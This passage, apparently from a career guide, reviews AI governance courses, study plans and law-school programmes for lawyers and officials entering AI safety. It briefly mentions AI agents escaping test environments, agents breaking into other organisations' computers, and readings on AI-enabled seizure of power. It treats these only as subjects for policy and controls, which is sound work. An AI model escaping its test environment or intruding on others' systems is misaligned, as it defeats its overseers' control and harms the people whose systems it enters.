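The main public forums are the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, and LessWrong, an older site about reasoning where many AI safety researchers post. Slack and Discord groups are better for quick questions. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities* lists groups and rates how active they are. Two that it rates as very active are the Discord server of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development and has local chapters. It also lists a reading group that discusses papers every two weeks, which officials could join even if they have to avoid campaigns.

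Posting online can bring expert feedback quickly. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a web designer, questioned the common advice that newcomers should write in public. Within a day, a hiring manager, Ben West, replied that he shared her doubts and suggested that applicants demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for. Policy jobs usually involve writing, so the advice to write in public suits a lawyer better than a web designer.

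Other requests get no answer. *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, an EA Forum post with five questions about a new careers site, had no comments by June 2026. Some people are also reluctant to post. One commenter called writing on the EA Forum extremely intimidating and planned to go back to reading without posting. Sending a draft to three people, with one specific question for each, is often easier.

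Communities also help people find collaborators and jobs. Marais, for example, redesigned the events page for AISafety.com as a volunteer. Local groups can be even more useful, but they depend on who runs them. A careers adviser described below introduced someone in New York to a local organiser, who got them into events, but the adviser didn't know how to do the same for someone in Boston.

Lawyers have fewer options. The barrister found few posts about law on either forum and recommended following individual scholars such as Gabriel Weil, Cullen O'Keefe and Gillian Hadfield. They also suggested pressing local bar associations to offer AI training. That may be a good way to meet other interested lawyers, even if the training covers only AI tools.

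### Where communities fail newcomers

Insiders and newcomers often mean different things by "AI safety". In May 2026, a former Google employee who does community work for effective altruism in San Francisco invited laid-off workers to discuss careers in the field, and 27 people asked for calls within a day. In *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, written after about 11 of the calls, the adviser had expected people who already worried about catastrophic risks, but many callers needed an introduction to the field.

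Several of the newcomers had worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, and they assumed that AI safety was an extension of that job. One worried that an AI-generated advert might contain satanic symbols. The adviser's own resource guide overwhelmed people new to the field, as did a job board filtered by seniority. The adviser concluded that newcomers need a knowledgeable person to guide them through such lists. The sample was small and apparently made up mostly of technology workers, but the barrister also struggled with too much information.

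The adviser also found it hard to convince people about catastrophic risk unless they already shared the outlook of effective altruism or longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. That may have been true of those callers, but the Illinois Act now makes catastrophic risk a matter of law, which gives lawyers a reason to take it seriously whatever they think about future generations.

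Most of the replies were congratulations. Someone from BlueDot reported five course applications that credited the post. Another reader urged people to send five career resources to software engineers they knew, although the adviser had just explained that sending people lists doesn't work. The adviser's July update was more encouraging. One of the people advised had reached late-stage interviews for an operations job, and another had won a place on a frontier security residency, though nobody knows whether either would have done so without the calls.

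Not knowing the vocabulary can also keep people from getting jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as its events and terms, more than professional skill. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers wanted. Most of the professionals came to the interviewers through an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have been more frustrated than average, but that wouldn't explain the hiring side's own description of the screening questions.

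Some of the advice people share is wrong for policy work. A reader of the interviews who had worked in public health for over 20 years, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She had heard this both in general conversation and about specific projects, and she replied that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information. Applicants for regulatory jobs can ignore this criticism, since knowledge of how government works is one of the main skills those jobs require, and they can get the best advice from people who have held government jobs.

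Critics also accuse people in the field of listening mainly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A reader of *AI safety is maturing*, an earlier study by some of the same interviewers, called the preference for hiring insiders tribal and typical of a young field. Ismaili replied for the study that "maturing" described a process and that the field had become easier for outsiders to understand, but this doesn't really address the complaint about hiring insiders.

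*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who disagreed about the main risks more than McLean expected. The interviews can't show whether people in the field hear views from outside it, so a newcomer still needs to look for those elsewhere, for instance in the comments that trade associations and civil liberties groups submit on a bill.

Nobody checks what a member of an online community has learned. The Atlas team asks readers how well they think they understood each chapter, but readers can overestimate their understanding. Working through the self-test or asking a critic to find mistakes in a memo is more reliable.

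### A 12-week plan

Self-study can also go on for too long. Marais treated her paid work as a side project for six months and still had no contract in the field when she wrote, and most of the professionals interviewed reported spending hundreds of hours on preparation and applications. The plan below takes 60 hours, at five hours a week, and ends with a two-page memo the learner can show employers.

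| Weeks | Hours | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Take a 90-minute introduction; read ten job adverts | One target job and a named reader for the memo |
| 2–3 | 10 | Read selected chapters of one textbook | A page of notes in the learner's own words |
| 4 | 5 | Study training compute and evaluations; do the self-test; choose a question | A question one sentence long |
| 5–6 | 10 | Read the statute and official guidance | A page of relevant provisions, with possible readings |
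| 7 | 5 | Read the best arguments on the other side | The strongest objection, stated fairly |
| 8 | 5 | Write an outline; discuss it with someone who has done similar work | A provisional answer in one paragraph |
| 9 | 5 | Write the full draft | Two pages |
| 10 | 5 | Send it to three readers; check every fact against its source | Corrections and comments |
| 11 | 5 | Rewrite | A final version |
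| 12 | 5 | Publish it or send it to the intended reader; choose the next step | A writing sample and one application |

The memo could address the Illinois question for the state's emergency management agency, using the earlier example of a model that one company trained and a second modified. The first paragraph recommends guidance that treats the second company as the developer, because its work took the model past the threshold. The memo then sets out the relevant provisions and compares two alternatives. Holding the first company responsible would impose duties on it for something another company did, and waiting for a dispute could leave a powerful model without an audit.

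The strongest objection is that a company responsible for only 18 percent of the operations may not have "trained" the model in the Act's sense, and an agency can't rewrite a statute through guidance. The author could reply that the count includes later modifications, so the legislature probably expected modifiers to matter. If that reading fails, the author should use the memo to ask the legislature to amend the Act before the audit duty begins in 2028. The author also has to check the definition quoted earlier against the enacted law, because it comes from the version that one chamber passed.

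At the end of week 4, the clearest warning sign is a question that would take a whole book to answer. The learner should narrow it to one provision or one decision by one institution. A reading list that grows faster than the notes is also a bad sign. Someone who can't yet answer the self-test's questions on compute and test results should spend week 5 on those and do less legal reading.

The plan is in trouble if, by week 8, the learner still can't state an answer in a paragraph, knows the law only from summaries, hasn't named anyone with the power to carry out the recommendation, or hasn't shown anyone the outline. More reading is unlikely to help then. The learner should narrow the question again, write a rough draft in week 9 even if it's poor, and ask a reader where the argument fails. A learner who keeps missing the weekly hours may do better on a cohort course, where other people expect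 the work on a fixed date.

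## Short courses

A cohort course provides a reading list that someone else has cut down and a few people who notice when a participant hasn't prepared, both of which the 12-week plan leaves to the learner. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance deserves the closest look because other teachers have built on it. Nie's *AI Governance*, a 2024 course at Sciences Po in Paris, followed BlueDot's 2023 curriculum. The organisers of the *Canadian AI Policy Course* treat BlueDot's governance course as enough background for their applicants.

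### Frontier AI Governance, unit by unit

BlueDot's course has six units. Each takes four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour live online discussion, for a total of 36 to 42 hours. Participants can do one unit a week for six weeks or one a day for six days, though the daily schedule is hard to combine with a job. BlueDot asks applicants when they are available and tries to match them with a suitable group. The course is free and requires no technical qualification, though BlueDot advises some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks.

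BlueDot Impact's Unit 1 opens with an article on takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might go from matching people to far surpassing them) and an academic overview of AI governance. The next lessons cover how to judge claims about AI, two organisations that measure AI progress (METR and Epoch), and system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested new models. The unit ends with a reading on how governments can prepare for AI without relying on companies' promises. This may be the most useful unit for a lawyer who hopes to work at a regulator or in-house.

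BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* is about who can act, and when. Its readings include the summary for policymakers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a comparison of companies' safety policies, and one article each on China's view of AI risks and Britain's role in governance. An exercise called "Map it out" follows.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* introduces "theories of victory", which are accounts of how the world could get through the arrival of very powerful AI safely. A lesson called "Face off" then contrasts two approaches. In the first, governments regulate AI through computing power, since the chips needed for frontier AI are physical objects that officials can count and track. The second is private governance, in which independent bodies certify developers, who gain some protection from lawsuits in return. The unit's exercise is called "Argue it out (with yourself)".

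BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* covers the most speculative material. It allots two hours and 20 minutes to four readings on how a small group could use AI to seize power and on an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. Another hour and 20 minutes goes to a lesson called "Reframing the debate", and an hour to an exercise about governing under acceleration. Lawyers who work mainly from statutes will find much of this new.

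BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covers disputed questions. Its readings on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, include a paper on alternatives to releasing the most capable models, a paper on the effects of openness on society, and an article on China's open models. Its readings on slowing development include a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early and an essay titled *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Another reading covers a position between these two, if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular dangerous capability.

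In August 2026, BlueDot had marked three of the unit's five questions "wip" (work in progress): how much control governments should have over AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), the prospects for international governance, and the geopolitics of technologies with both civilian and catastrophic uses. The same questions had appeared without the mark in March, so BlueDot is probably rewriting them. These questions are the closest to a diplomat's work, so a diplomat should ask before applying how far the rewriting has got.

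BlueDot Impact's last unit, *Unit 6*, is about careers. It contains guides to policy work, including one on where to work in American AI policy, and a second page lists four fellowships to consider. Participants draw up a roadmap for their next steps.

A participant who does every exercise should finish with some briefing material, a map of the institutions involved, an argument they have tried to rebut themselves, and a plan. BlueDot doesn't advertise marks, an examination or a final paper. Participants discuss their work with their group and its leader, a "Teaching Fellow" who works in AI governance.

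BlueDot also says the course doesn't cover corporate compliance or include a full-time research placement. The lack of a placement is the main difference from a fellowship, and participants shouldn't expect to leave with a finished piece of research or a mentor who has watched them work for months.

### How the course changed from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 syllabus, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, required almost no prior knowledge of AI. Of its 695 minutes of core reading, 260 covered machine learning and the risks of AI before the first lesson on regulation. The later weeks covered standards, limiting the spread of dangerous AI, international agreements and careers, and a project track followed.

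The 2024 version kept that structure. BlueDot advertised it on AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* page as eight weeks of reading and discussion and four weeks on a project of the participant's own, at around five hours a week. BlueDot wrote the curriculum with specialists at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

BlueDot also offered a shorter version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which covered an adapted curriculum in about 15 hours over one week. BlueDot last updated the older *Governance Course* in April 2025, and anyone could also take that course on their own.

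The figures below compare the 2024 course with its 2026 successor, using the weekly hours that BlueDot gives for each.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and exercises | 16–24 hours | 24–30 hours |
| Live discussion of the material | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| Project | Four weeks, with a weekly discussion of one to two hours | No project phase |
| Time to finish | 12 weeks | Six days or six weeks |
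| Main audience | Policymakers, policy researchers, technical people moving into governance | The same technical people, plus professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy, economics and journalism, and people still choosing a career |

The taught part is about as long as before, but participants spend more of it preparing and less of it talking. The main cut is the project, which has no equivalent in the 2026 course. In 2024 BlueDot gave one certificate for finishing the taught weeks and another for submitting a project, and it reported that the best projects had put people in touch with government policy teams.

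BlueDot Impact's governance course no longer has to teach the basics because BlueDot now offers a separate course, AGI Strategy, which it says most people take before they specialise. BlueDot says in *Course website consolidation* that it merged its websites because many students were taking both AI and biosecurity courses and because several sites were harder to maintain than one. The reason for ending the project phase is less clear. Cost may have played a part, since the 2024 course cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant. BlueDot now also makes grants of up to $20,000 for projects, which could fund a graduate's research but don't come with a weekly group to criticise it.

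### Alternatives, and what each prepares people for

The most concentrated alternative is a bootcamp. ML4Good, better known for technical AI safety bootcamps, has added one on governance. A 2026 job listing that appears to be for it, *Governance Head Teacher*, describes bootcamps in France for early-career people who want to enter safety, policy or strategy roles. The teacher covers governance, strategy and communication and also advises participants individually, which BlueDot doesn't promise on its course page. A bootcamp suits people who can leave home for the whole programme, which is difficult for most people with a demanding job or small children.

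The Canadian AI Policy Course is for people who already know the risks of AI and want to work on Canadian policy. Its organisers look for early-career applicants with the most potential to do original policy work. They believe advanced general-purpose AI could arrive much sooner than most people realise. According to *How to take this course*, by the Canadian group AI Governance and Safety (AIGS), the group ran a pilot with a selected cohort in summer 2025, then turned the material into a self-paced course for its members. Each unit has learning objectives, readings, reflection questions and a plan for a 90-minute class that a group can run itself.

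Universities also offer short courses to working professionals. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance, Safety, and Risk Assessment for Policy Makers* requires no background. The instructors, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum and Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership on AI, cover the OECD and UNESCO principles, compare national AI strategies, and compare privacy laws with AI laws. They finish by taking students through developing an AI policy.

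The course is good preparation for an official who has to write a ministry's AI strategy, but less good for one who has to question a frontier developer. "Safety" here mostly means assessing and managing the risks of AI systems in general. Some of the listed tools are old, such as Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing whether a learning system avoids accidents, which OpenAI released in 2019. The course page doesn't give the hours or the cost, so an applicant should ask about both, and about when the university last updated the material.

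The AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional) is a certificate from IAPP, a privacy body that expanded into AI governance. Candidates pay to take an exam. *AIGP Certification Masterclass*, David's preparation course with more than 20 hours of video and 400 practice questions, lists four areas that the exam tests: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, governing its development, and governing its use. His lectures cover data protection law, bias, impact assessments, and how to set up a governance committee inside a company. They also mention misaligned AI and concentration of power, but these are a small part of a syllabus about running an organisation's AI programme.

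| Course | Time | Admission and price | Jurisdiction | Assessment | Main view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Governance | About 40 hours | By application; free | Mostly US examples, with the UK, EU and China | Completion certificate, no marks | Catastrophe, racing and seizure of power involving frontier AI |
| Governance bootcamp | Intensive, in person | Early-career applicants; check the current price | Held in France | Individual guidance | AI safety and strategy |
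| Canadian AI Policy Course | Self-paced, or 90-minute group classes | Members of AIGS | Canada | None, and no certificate | Advanced general-purpose AI, perhaps soon |
| Carnegie Mellon's course | Ask the university | No background needed; ask about the price | Worldwide | A case study, but no advertised exam | Risks that standard frameworks can assess |
| AIGP certificate | 20 hours or more of preparation | Exam fee | Several, with much on European data protection | Exam with scenarios and case studies | Harm to people, and legal or reputational damage to organisations |

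The first three prepare people for public policy, and the AIGP prepares them for compliance. Carnegie Mellon's course falls between the two. The Center for AI Safety also teaches an online course that follows Hendrycks's textbook, so it suits someone who wants a broad account of the risks before choosing a policy question.

Two other courses address narrower gaps. *Course Content Writer* (Arcadia Impact, 2025) describes a planned five-day course that teaches non-technical policy people how frontier AI works, who supplies the chips and models, and how evaluations can inform policy. It could suit an official who struggled with the earlier self-test on compute. *Introducing Deep Dive* announces a second-level policy course from ENAIS, a European AI safety network, for the many people who finish an introduction with basic knowledge but can't yet handle international regulation or the geopolitics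 of AI.

### What a discussion group adds to the reading

Almost anyone can get the reading without joining a course, so the benefit of a facilitated course is learning with other people. Landes (2026) writes in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that groups can use BlueDot's curricula largely without asking permission.

A good discussion group makes it hard to hold a vague opinion. Someone may privately conclude that governments should license frontier models without noticing that they can't say which agency would issue the licence, who would staff it, or what it would do about a model that anyone can download. A former procurement officer in the group may ask those questions. Mixed groups are probably better at this than groups of lawyers, who tend to find the same flaws.

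Group size limits how much each person can speak. In 2024, BlueDot groups had about six participants and a facilitator, so each person could speak for about 17 minutes in a two-hour session. AIGS's class plans allow up to 16 people in 90 minutes. A full class would leave each person under six minutes unless the organiser split it into smaller groups, as the plans allow.

The evidence for this comes mainly from the providers. BlueDot reported in 2024 that participants said they valued the live sessions. It also quoted Matthew Bradbury, an economist who went on to work on AI risk in the British government, who called the course the first step in his career in AI safety. Providers choose which testimonials to publish, and these leave out people who dropped out, so they show that the course can help someone but not how often it does.

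A group of colleagues can get some of the same benefits without a provider. AIGS suggests that one person organises the meetings while participants take turns to lead. The leader reads the class plan beforehand and adjusts the exercises, then collects feedback for the next leader. This takes more work than joining a course, and an inexperienced leader may not notice when the group agrees on something false.

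### What a certificate tells an employer

BlueDot Impact describes its certificate as a completion certificate that people can share publicly, and it has an attendance policy. An employer can infer that the holder kept to a timetable and encountered the field's main ideas. That has some value with employers who screen for familiarity with the AI safety community, but the certificate doesn't distinguish the best participant in a group from the one who spoke least.

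The AIGP certificate is stronger evidence of knowledge because people can fail the exam, but the knowledge is of a different kind. David tells his students that the exam tests reading comprehension as much as the subject, and that certificates gain prestige partly by being hard to get. He sells exam preparation, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but candidates do have to work through scenarios and case studies. A company hiring a compliance officer can reasonably ask for the AIGP, while a legislator's office hiring someone to draft an incident-reporting bill would learn more from a two-page memo the applicant had written.

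University courses for credit assess students more strictly. At Stanford University, non-law students taking an AI governance course must write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words and, in groups of up to three, a policy memo. Teachers grade both. An employer can read the memo and judge the writing directly. BlueDot participants can get close to this by turning a course exercise into a memo and asking an official to criticise it.

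### Criticisms and the providers' replies

BlueDot acknowledges that the course draws heavily on American examples, but says participants also study the UK, the EU, China and international coordination, and examine how political context affects what will work in each place. That is fair, but Unit 2 assigns no reading devoted mainly to the EU, where the AI Office now enforces the most detailed rules. Someone preparing for a job in Brussels would benefit from spending extra time on the AI Act. Independent groups can simply replace American readings with local ones.

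The lack of graded work matters more. A policy specialist who leads BlueDot groups complains in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* that funders spend a lot on courses and fellowships while newcomers have very few chances to do policy work. As a result, people can't find out whether they are suited to it before they apply. BlueDot says its course lets people test their interest "through substantive work and discussion", and offers grants for projects afterwards. But enjoying six discussions about AI policy doesn't show that a person can write well for a minister. The 2024 project phase gave participants at least some warning if they were unsuited to the work, so dropping it made this criticism more serious.

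The reading list is too varied to support another possible criticism, that the course teaches one school of thought in which very powerful AI may arrive soon and the main task is to prevent catastrophe. Besides the essay against a pause, BlueDot assigns *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes how much good powerful AI could do. The private governance proposal in Unit 3 gives government a smaller role than most safety researchers favour.

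Even so, the listed readings disagree mostly about what to do if AI becomes extremely powerful. Fewer seem to question whether it will, or to argue that governments should put present harms such as discrimination first. *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, instead organises the subject around three rival intellectual communities, including accelerationists, who expect AI to improve human life dramatically. A course built that way makes students learn each side's premises before its policies. BlueDot participants can do something similar by reading a critic of the whole safety agenda before Unit 4.

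The quality of the group leaders is the hardest thing for an applicant to check. In its 2024 advertising, BlueDot called its facilitators experts in AI governance. But in *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, it listed academic or professional experience in AI governance or public policy among its criteria and said it expected many strong candidates not to meet them all. That is normal in a job advert, but it means the leaders' expertise could vary a good deal between groups.

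BlueDot tries to limit the variation. Applicants for that post had to run a practice session with the interviewers playing the participants, which is a better test of teaching than a CV. In another advert, BlueDot rules out people who prefer lecturing, lack direct experience of the field or can't challenge participants. It offers $250 a session, or $1,500 for taking one group through six units, and each session involves about three hours of preparation and two of discussion. These precautions are sensible, but comparable ratings of the groups would be better evidence. A participant who gets a weak leader should ask to move early, since a third of the course is over after two sessions.

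### Two worked choices

Consider an official who has spent 12 years at a telecoms regulator in an EU country and may soon help supervise AI companies. She knows how to run an investigation but has never read a system card. She can spare seven hours a week to study.

Her choice depends on which companies she will supervise. If she will check how banks and employers use AI, the AIGP covers much of what she needs, and her agency may recognise the certificate. If she will work on general-purpose models, she should take Frontier AI Governance over six weeks. The six-day version would use up more than a week's leave and give her no time to try the ideas at work between sessions.

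She should spend the week before the course on Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, to make up for the course's American examples. In Unit 1 she can write her briefing about a real system card, listing what a regulator would still need to ask. The career material in Unit 6 matters less to her, so she could use those hours to turn the briefing into a draft information request and show it to a colleague. If her office forbids her to discuss pending cases with outsiders, she and four colleagues could run the curriculum themselves and apply it to actual files.

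Another example is a final-year politics student in Toronto who hopes to work for a think tank or the civil service. He writes well but has no policy experience, his exams are in April, and he has a free week in December. The AIGP would cost him money and prepare him for a job he doesn't want. A bootcamp in France might suit him later, if the dates don't clash with his exams.

He should start with BlueDot's free 90-minute introduction and then take the six-day version of Frontier AI Governance in December. BlueDot would probably recommend that many beginners take AGI Strategy first. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours each, so taking both would require 65 to 80 hours and give him two certificates but no writing sample. He would do better to read a textbook's introductory chapters before December and save at least 25 hours in January for a memo on one Canadian policy question.

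His application needs care, even though the course is free. BlueDot reported in 2024 that four mistakes accounted for 92 percent of its rejections. It advised applicants to explain their own part in any group project and to check that strangers can open the link to their CV. Explaining their own part matters most for a student whose main experience is a model parliament and a shared dissertation survey.

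After the memo, he can join AIGS and work through the Canadian course with at least three other members, the minimum for its class plans. They could criticise his memo at the first meeting. If by February he is avoiding the writing and looking forward only to the discussions, he should look at jobs running programmes or in advocacy before he spends the spring applying for research posts.

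## Training for law students and practising lawyers

Law schools can spend a whole term on AI risk and grade students' writing about it, which most of the short courses above don't do. In 2023 Kevin Frazier, then an assistant professor at St. Thomas University in Florida, published a free template for a law school course on AI risk, for other teachers to copy and change.

### Frazier's template course

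Frazier wrote the syllabus during a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, and added recorded lectures by other scholars, according to his LawAI profile, *Kevin Frazier*. The syllabus is on Open Casebook, a site for free legal teaching materials, as *Regulating AI*.

Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, an introduction for teachers, sets out a 16-week course that requires no prior knowledge of AI. By the end, students should be able to classify AI risks, do research outside legal databases, judge whether a proposal would work under existing law, and argue for it in writing and in person. Frazier also hopes the course will bring more young professionals into AI safety and lead to more legal scholarship on it.

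He argues for teaching the subject because new technologies spread faster than they used to, leaving lawmakers less time to respond. The telephone took nearly 70 years to reach 30 percent of Americans and the internet about 15, while ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months. The comparison is loose, since trying a free website takes much less commitment than buying a telephone. But a student who graduates in three years will probably work under AI laws that don't exist yet, which is a good reason to teach methods as well as current rules.

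Most of the marks go to a project on one risk and the student's own proposals for reducing it.

| Work | Share of the mark | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Project: literature review | 15% | Summarises about ten sources from several disciplines |
| Project: policy memo | 30% | Writes to a specific person who could adopt or promote the proposal |
| Project: pitch | 15% | Presents the proposal in ten minutes |
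| Threat exercises | 25% | Writes at least two short memos, of which the best two count |
| Participation | 10% | Contributes in class and completes optional preparatory tasks |
| News briefing | 5% | Gives a five-minute update on a development in AI safety |

Half of the memo's marks are for how well the proposal addresses the risk and how well the student judges the proposal's chances, and only a sixth are for the writing. Those are sensible priorities for policy work. The pitch is easier to criticise because classmates score it, so a popular student may do better than a careful one. Teachers also need to fix inconsistencies in the rules before term starts. For instance, the timetable has dates for four threat exercises, but the instructions let students submit no more than three.

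For each threat exercise, a student picks a threat and writes a memo of two to four pages on what makes it more likely, who could change that, what they could do, which laws help or hinder them, and how to get them to act. For example, a student could pick the AI agents that escaped from test environments, described at the start. One factor that makes escape more likely is an internet connection in the test environment. The developer's security team could cut the connection or require a second person to approve it. Article 55 of the AI Act supports such a rule, but the Act's exemption for testing may hinder it. The student could recommend that the AI Office publish its reading of the exemption, and address the memo to the official who would draft that reading.

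Some of the ready-made class exercises are also good. In Open Casebook's unit on disinformation, *Threat 2*, groups read a 2022 federal court ruling on a California law about medical misinformation. They identify how the court defined misinformation and applied the constitutional protection of free speech, then predict whether a law against AI disinformation would be upheld under the same reasoning. The exercise applies ordinary legal reasoning to a new subject, so law students can do it well.

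Other parts are unfinished or out of date. The units on speech, liability and contracts in Open Casebook's *AI and [specific areas of law]* have "TBD" where the exercise should be. The liability unit recommends a proposed European directive that the Commission later withdrew. The cyber exercise covers password guessing and fake reviews, which was reasonable in 2023, but a teacher today would want students to discuss agents that break into other organisations' computers. Much of the material on speech and government agencies concerns American law, so a teacher elsewhere would have to replace it.

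It isn't clear how many people have taught from the template. Frazier asks teachers to publish their adapted versions or send him a copy. He named no adopters in the introduction or in an interview for VentureBeat's *How should AI be governed?*, where he called the syllabus "a perpetual work in progress". The Legal Priorities Project and the Center for AI Safety supported the syllabus and gave feedback on it.

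He also planned an email list on which professors could share readings and exercises. According to his introduction as it stood in June 2026, the list had not formally launched and he wanted help with it. Law professors have instead organised themselves as researchers. Frazier and seven others wrote *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a first list of research questions and invites other scholars to work on the subject. He has also been a co-director of the Center for Law & AI Risk, according to Lawfare. Peter Salib, another of the eight, founded the center (University of Houston, *Peter N. Salib*). A teacher who wants help with a course could write to members of this group.

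### Law-school courses in 2025 and 2026

Anyone planning a course now has newer examples to work from. TaxProf Blog's *Farahany* (2025) reports that Nita Farahany of Duke University put much of her autumn 2025 course online, with detailed summaries of each class. A teacher could keep Frazier's assignments and use Farahany's summaries to update the content. The summaries are also useful to students whose law schools offer nothing on AI.

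Course titles are a poor guide to whether a course covers AI safety. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) points out that journalists use "AI legislation" for laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, and suggests asking which harm a law addresses, what should guide its design, and whose conduct it targets. The same questions are useful for reading course descriptions. Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025) announces a class on how organisations, governments and international bodies oversee AI, and its topics include risk, bias, ethics and privacy. A student who wants to work on catastrophic risk should ask how many weeks the class spends on frontier developers.

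Several schools now teach law students how AI works. At the University of Florida, *AI Foundations & Legal Practice* (Nguyen, 2025) covers the principles, capabilities and limits of AI before turning to regulation. Columbia Law School's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* combines technical tutorials with legal doctrine. Students are graded on a paper, which they can also use as a writing sample.

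The University of Virginia goes further by teaching law and computer science students together. In autumn 2025, two professors, one from each field, taught the class together every Friday morning. Mixed teams completed three projects in the first half of the term and spent the rest on one they chose themselves. Each computer science student also wrote reflections, worth 15 percent of the mark, on what they had learned from the projects. Team projects made up 60 percent, so students had to work with their partners to do well.

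Virginia's listed topics are mostly discrimination, explainability, copyright and privacy, so the course is better preparation for working with engineers than for work on catastrophic risk. Stanford University's AI governance course has a similar mix of teachers, from law, computer science and political science. The Berkman Klein Center's course at Harvard, which compares rival views of frontier AI, has the strongest safety content of these courses. Its guest speakers include Gabriel Weil on using tort law (the law of compensation for harm) to reduce catastrophic risk, and Tyler Whitmer on lawsuits intended to make AI safer.

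Some law schools have also set up programmes outside individual courses. The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* describes an initiative focused on AI safety, led by Yonathan Arbel. Frazier now leads a programme on AI innovation and law at Texas Law, where students take a separate series of modules on using AI tools.

A law clinic, in which students do supervised work for real clients, can teach things that a course can't. Misreading a test result could lose a client's case, whereas a Virginia team would only lose marks. Students whose school has a technology or consumer clinic should ask whether it takes AI matters and whether anyone technical would check their work.

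### Short programmes for lawyers

Practising lawyers can rarely attend a weekly class for a term. LawAI and UC Law San Francisco both offer programmes that take less than a week, but the programmes suit different people.

LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* describes a gathering of about 90 people in Warrenton, Virginia, from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July. It was open to American lawyers, law students and academics at any level of experience, and LawAI covered flights, accommodation and meals. Topics included liability and insurance law, the regulation of computing power, and what existing institutions can do about AI. Participants could present unfinished work in short talks.

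For anyone who already has a draft, the talks are the best reason to go, because they are a chance to find out what specialists think is wrong with it. A newcomer will hear many ideas in two days but test few of them. LawAI also runs research fellowships, so the Institute is a good place to ask former fellows what the work is like.

UC Law San Francisco's programme is closer to conventional professional training. The college's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* reports that the programme ran from 2 to 6 March 2026 with just over two dozen participants. The 20 instructors included regulators, academics, and counsel from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Sessions covered how AI systems work, global regulation, privacy, product liability, intellectual property and the use of AI in legal practice. Participants received a certificate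 of completion, and California lawyers could count more than 32 hours towards their continuing education.

That is about an hour and a half per instructor if divided evenly, which is enough to introduce a topic and take questions. The comments the college published are favourable but don't mention catastrophic risk. One participant most valued learning how lawyers can use AI in their daily work. A computer scientist from Brown University appreciated hearing from staff who had written some of the bills. The programme gives commercial lawyers an efficient overview. Its main value for someone moving into AI safety is probably the chance to question lawyers from frontier developers. The college's report doesn't give the price.

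### The AI Safety Law-a-thon

Participants in the AI Safety Law-a-thon, held in London and online over the weekend of 25 and 26 October 2025, had to produce legal work themselves. The event was run by AI-Plans, which had already organised hackathons on evaluating AI. Hernandez and Kumar (2025) wrote in *AI Safety Law-a-thon* that many talented lawyers don't contribute to AI safety because they have never had a chance to work with researchers in the field. They therefore wanted each team to pair a lawyer with a technical partner.

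AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* set three challenges, in which the lawyer developed a legal strategy and the technical partner wrote a risk report to support it:

- **Who pays when the model fails?** A system produces discriminatory results. The team works out whether the law puts the loss on the company that made the model, the one that built software on it, or the broker that used the software.
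- **Building a countersuit.** A frontier developer's standard contract pushes liability onto its customers. The team looks for defects that began in the developer's model and argues that the contract's disclaimers conflict with European law.
- **The non-replication trap.** A court asks whether a harmful result also appears in the original model. It doesn't, so the court blames the company that modified the model. The team explains why this reasoning can be wrong and what evidence would be better.

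The organisers had expected mainly law students, but more than 45 lawyers, including senior counsel, signed up within two days of the launch. The event still needed at least 40 technical people. When a lawyer from outside the field asked whether general legal experience would be useful, Hernandez (2025) replied in *Katalina Hernandez's Quick takes* that the lawyer would be welcome.

The event page shows "140 Went", but such counts usually reflect accepted registrations, so fewer people may have worked through the weekend. The figure also doesn't separate lawyers from researchers. AI-Plans promised legal arguments and risk reports, but published examples are hard to find. Without them, an outsider can't judge whether the pairs produced anything a court or client could use.

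Before the event, a commenter with a legal background questioned the credentials and preparation involved. Hernandez replied that she was an experienced professional, that most of the lawyers came from her own network or from professional groups, and that confirmed participants would receive preparatory materials. She had not worked with AI-Plans before. Its 2023 hackathon had attracted well-known safety researchers as judges, but this was evidence only that AI-Plans could run a technical event. The Law-a-thon's own five advisers were more reassuring because they included a legal researcher who had worked on many cases, a New York lawyer who reviews AI contracts, and a contributor to the EU's Code of Practice. They were to judge the work and give feedback, which few short courses offer.

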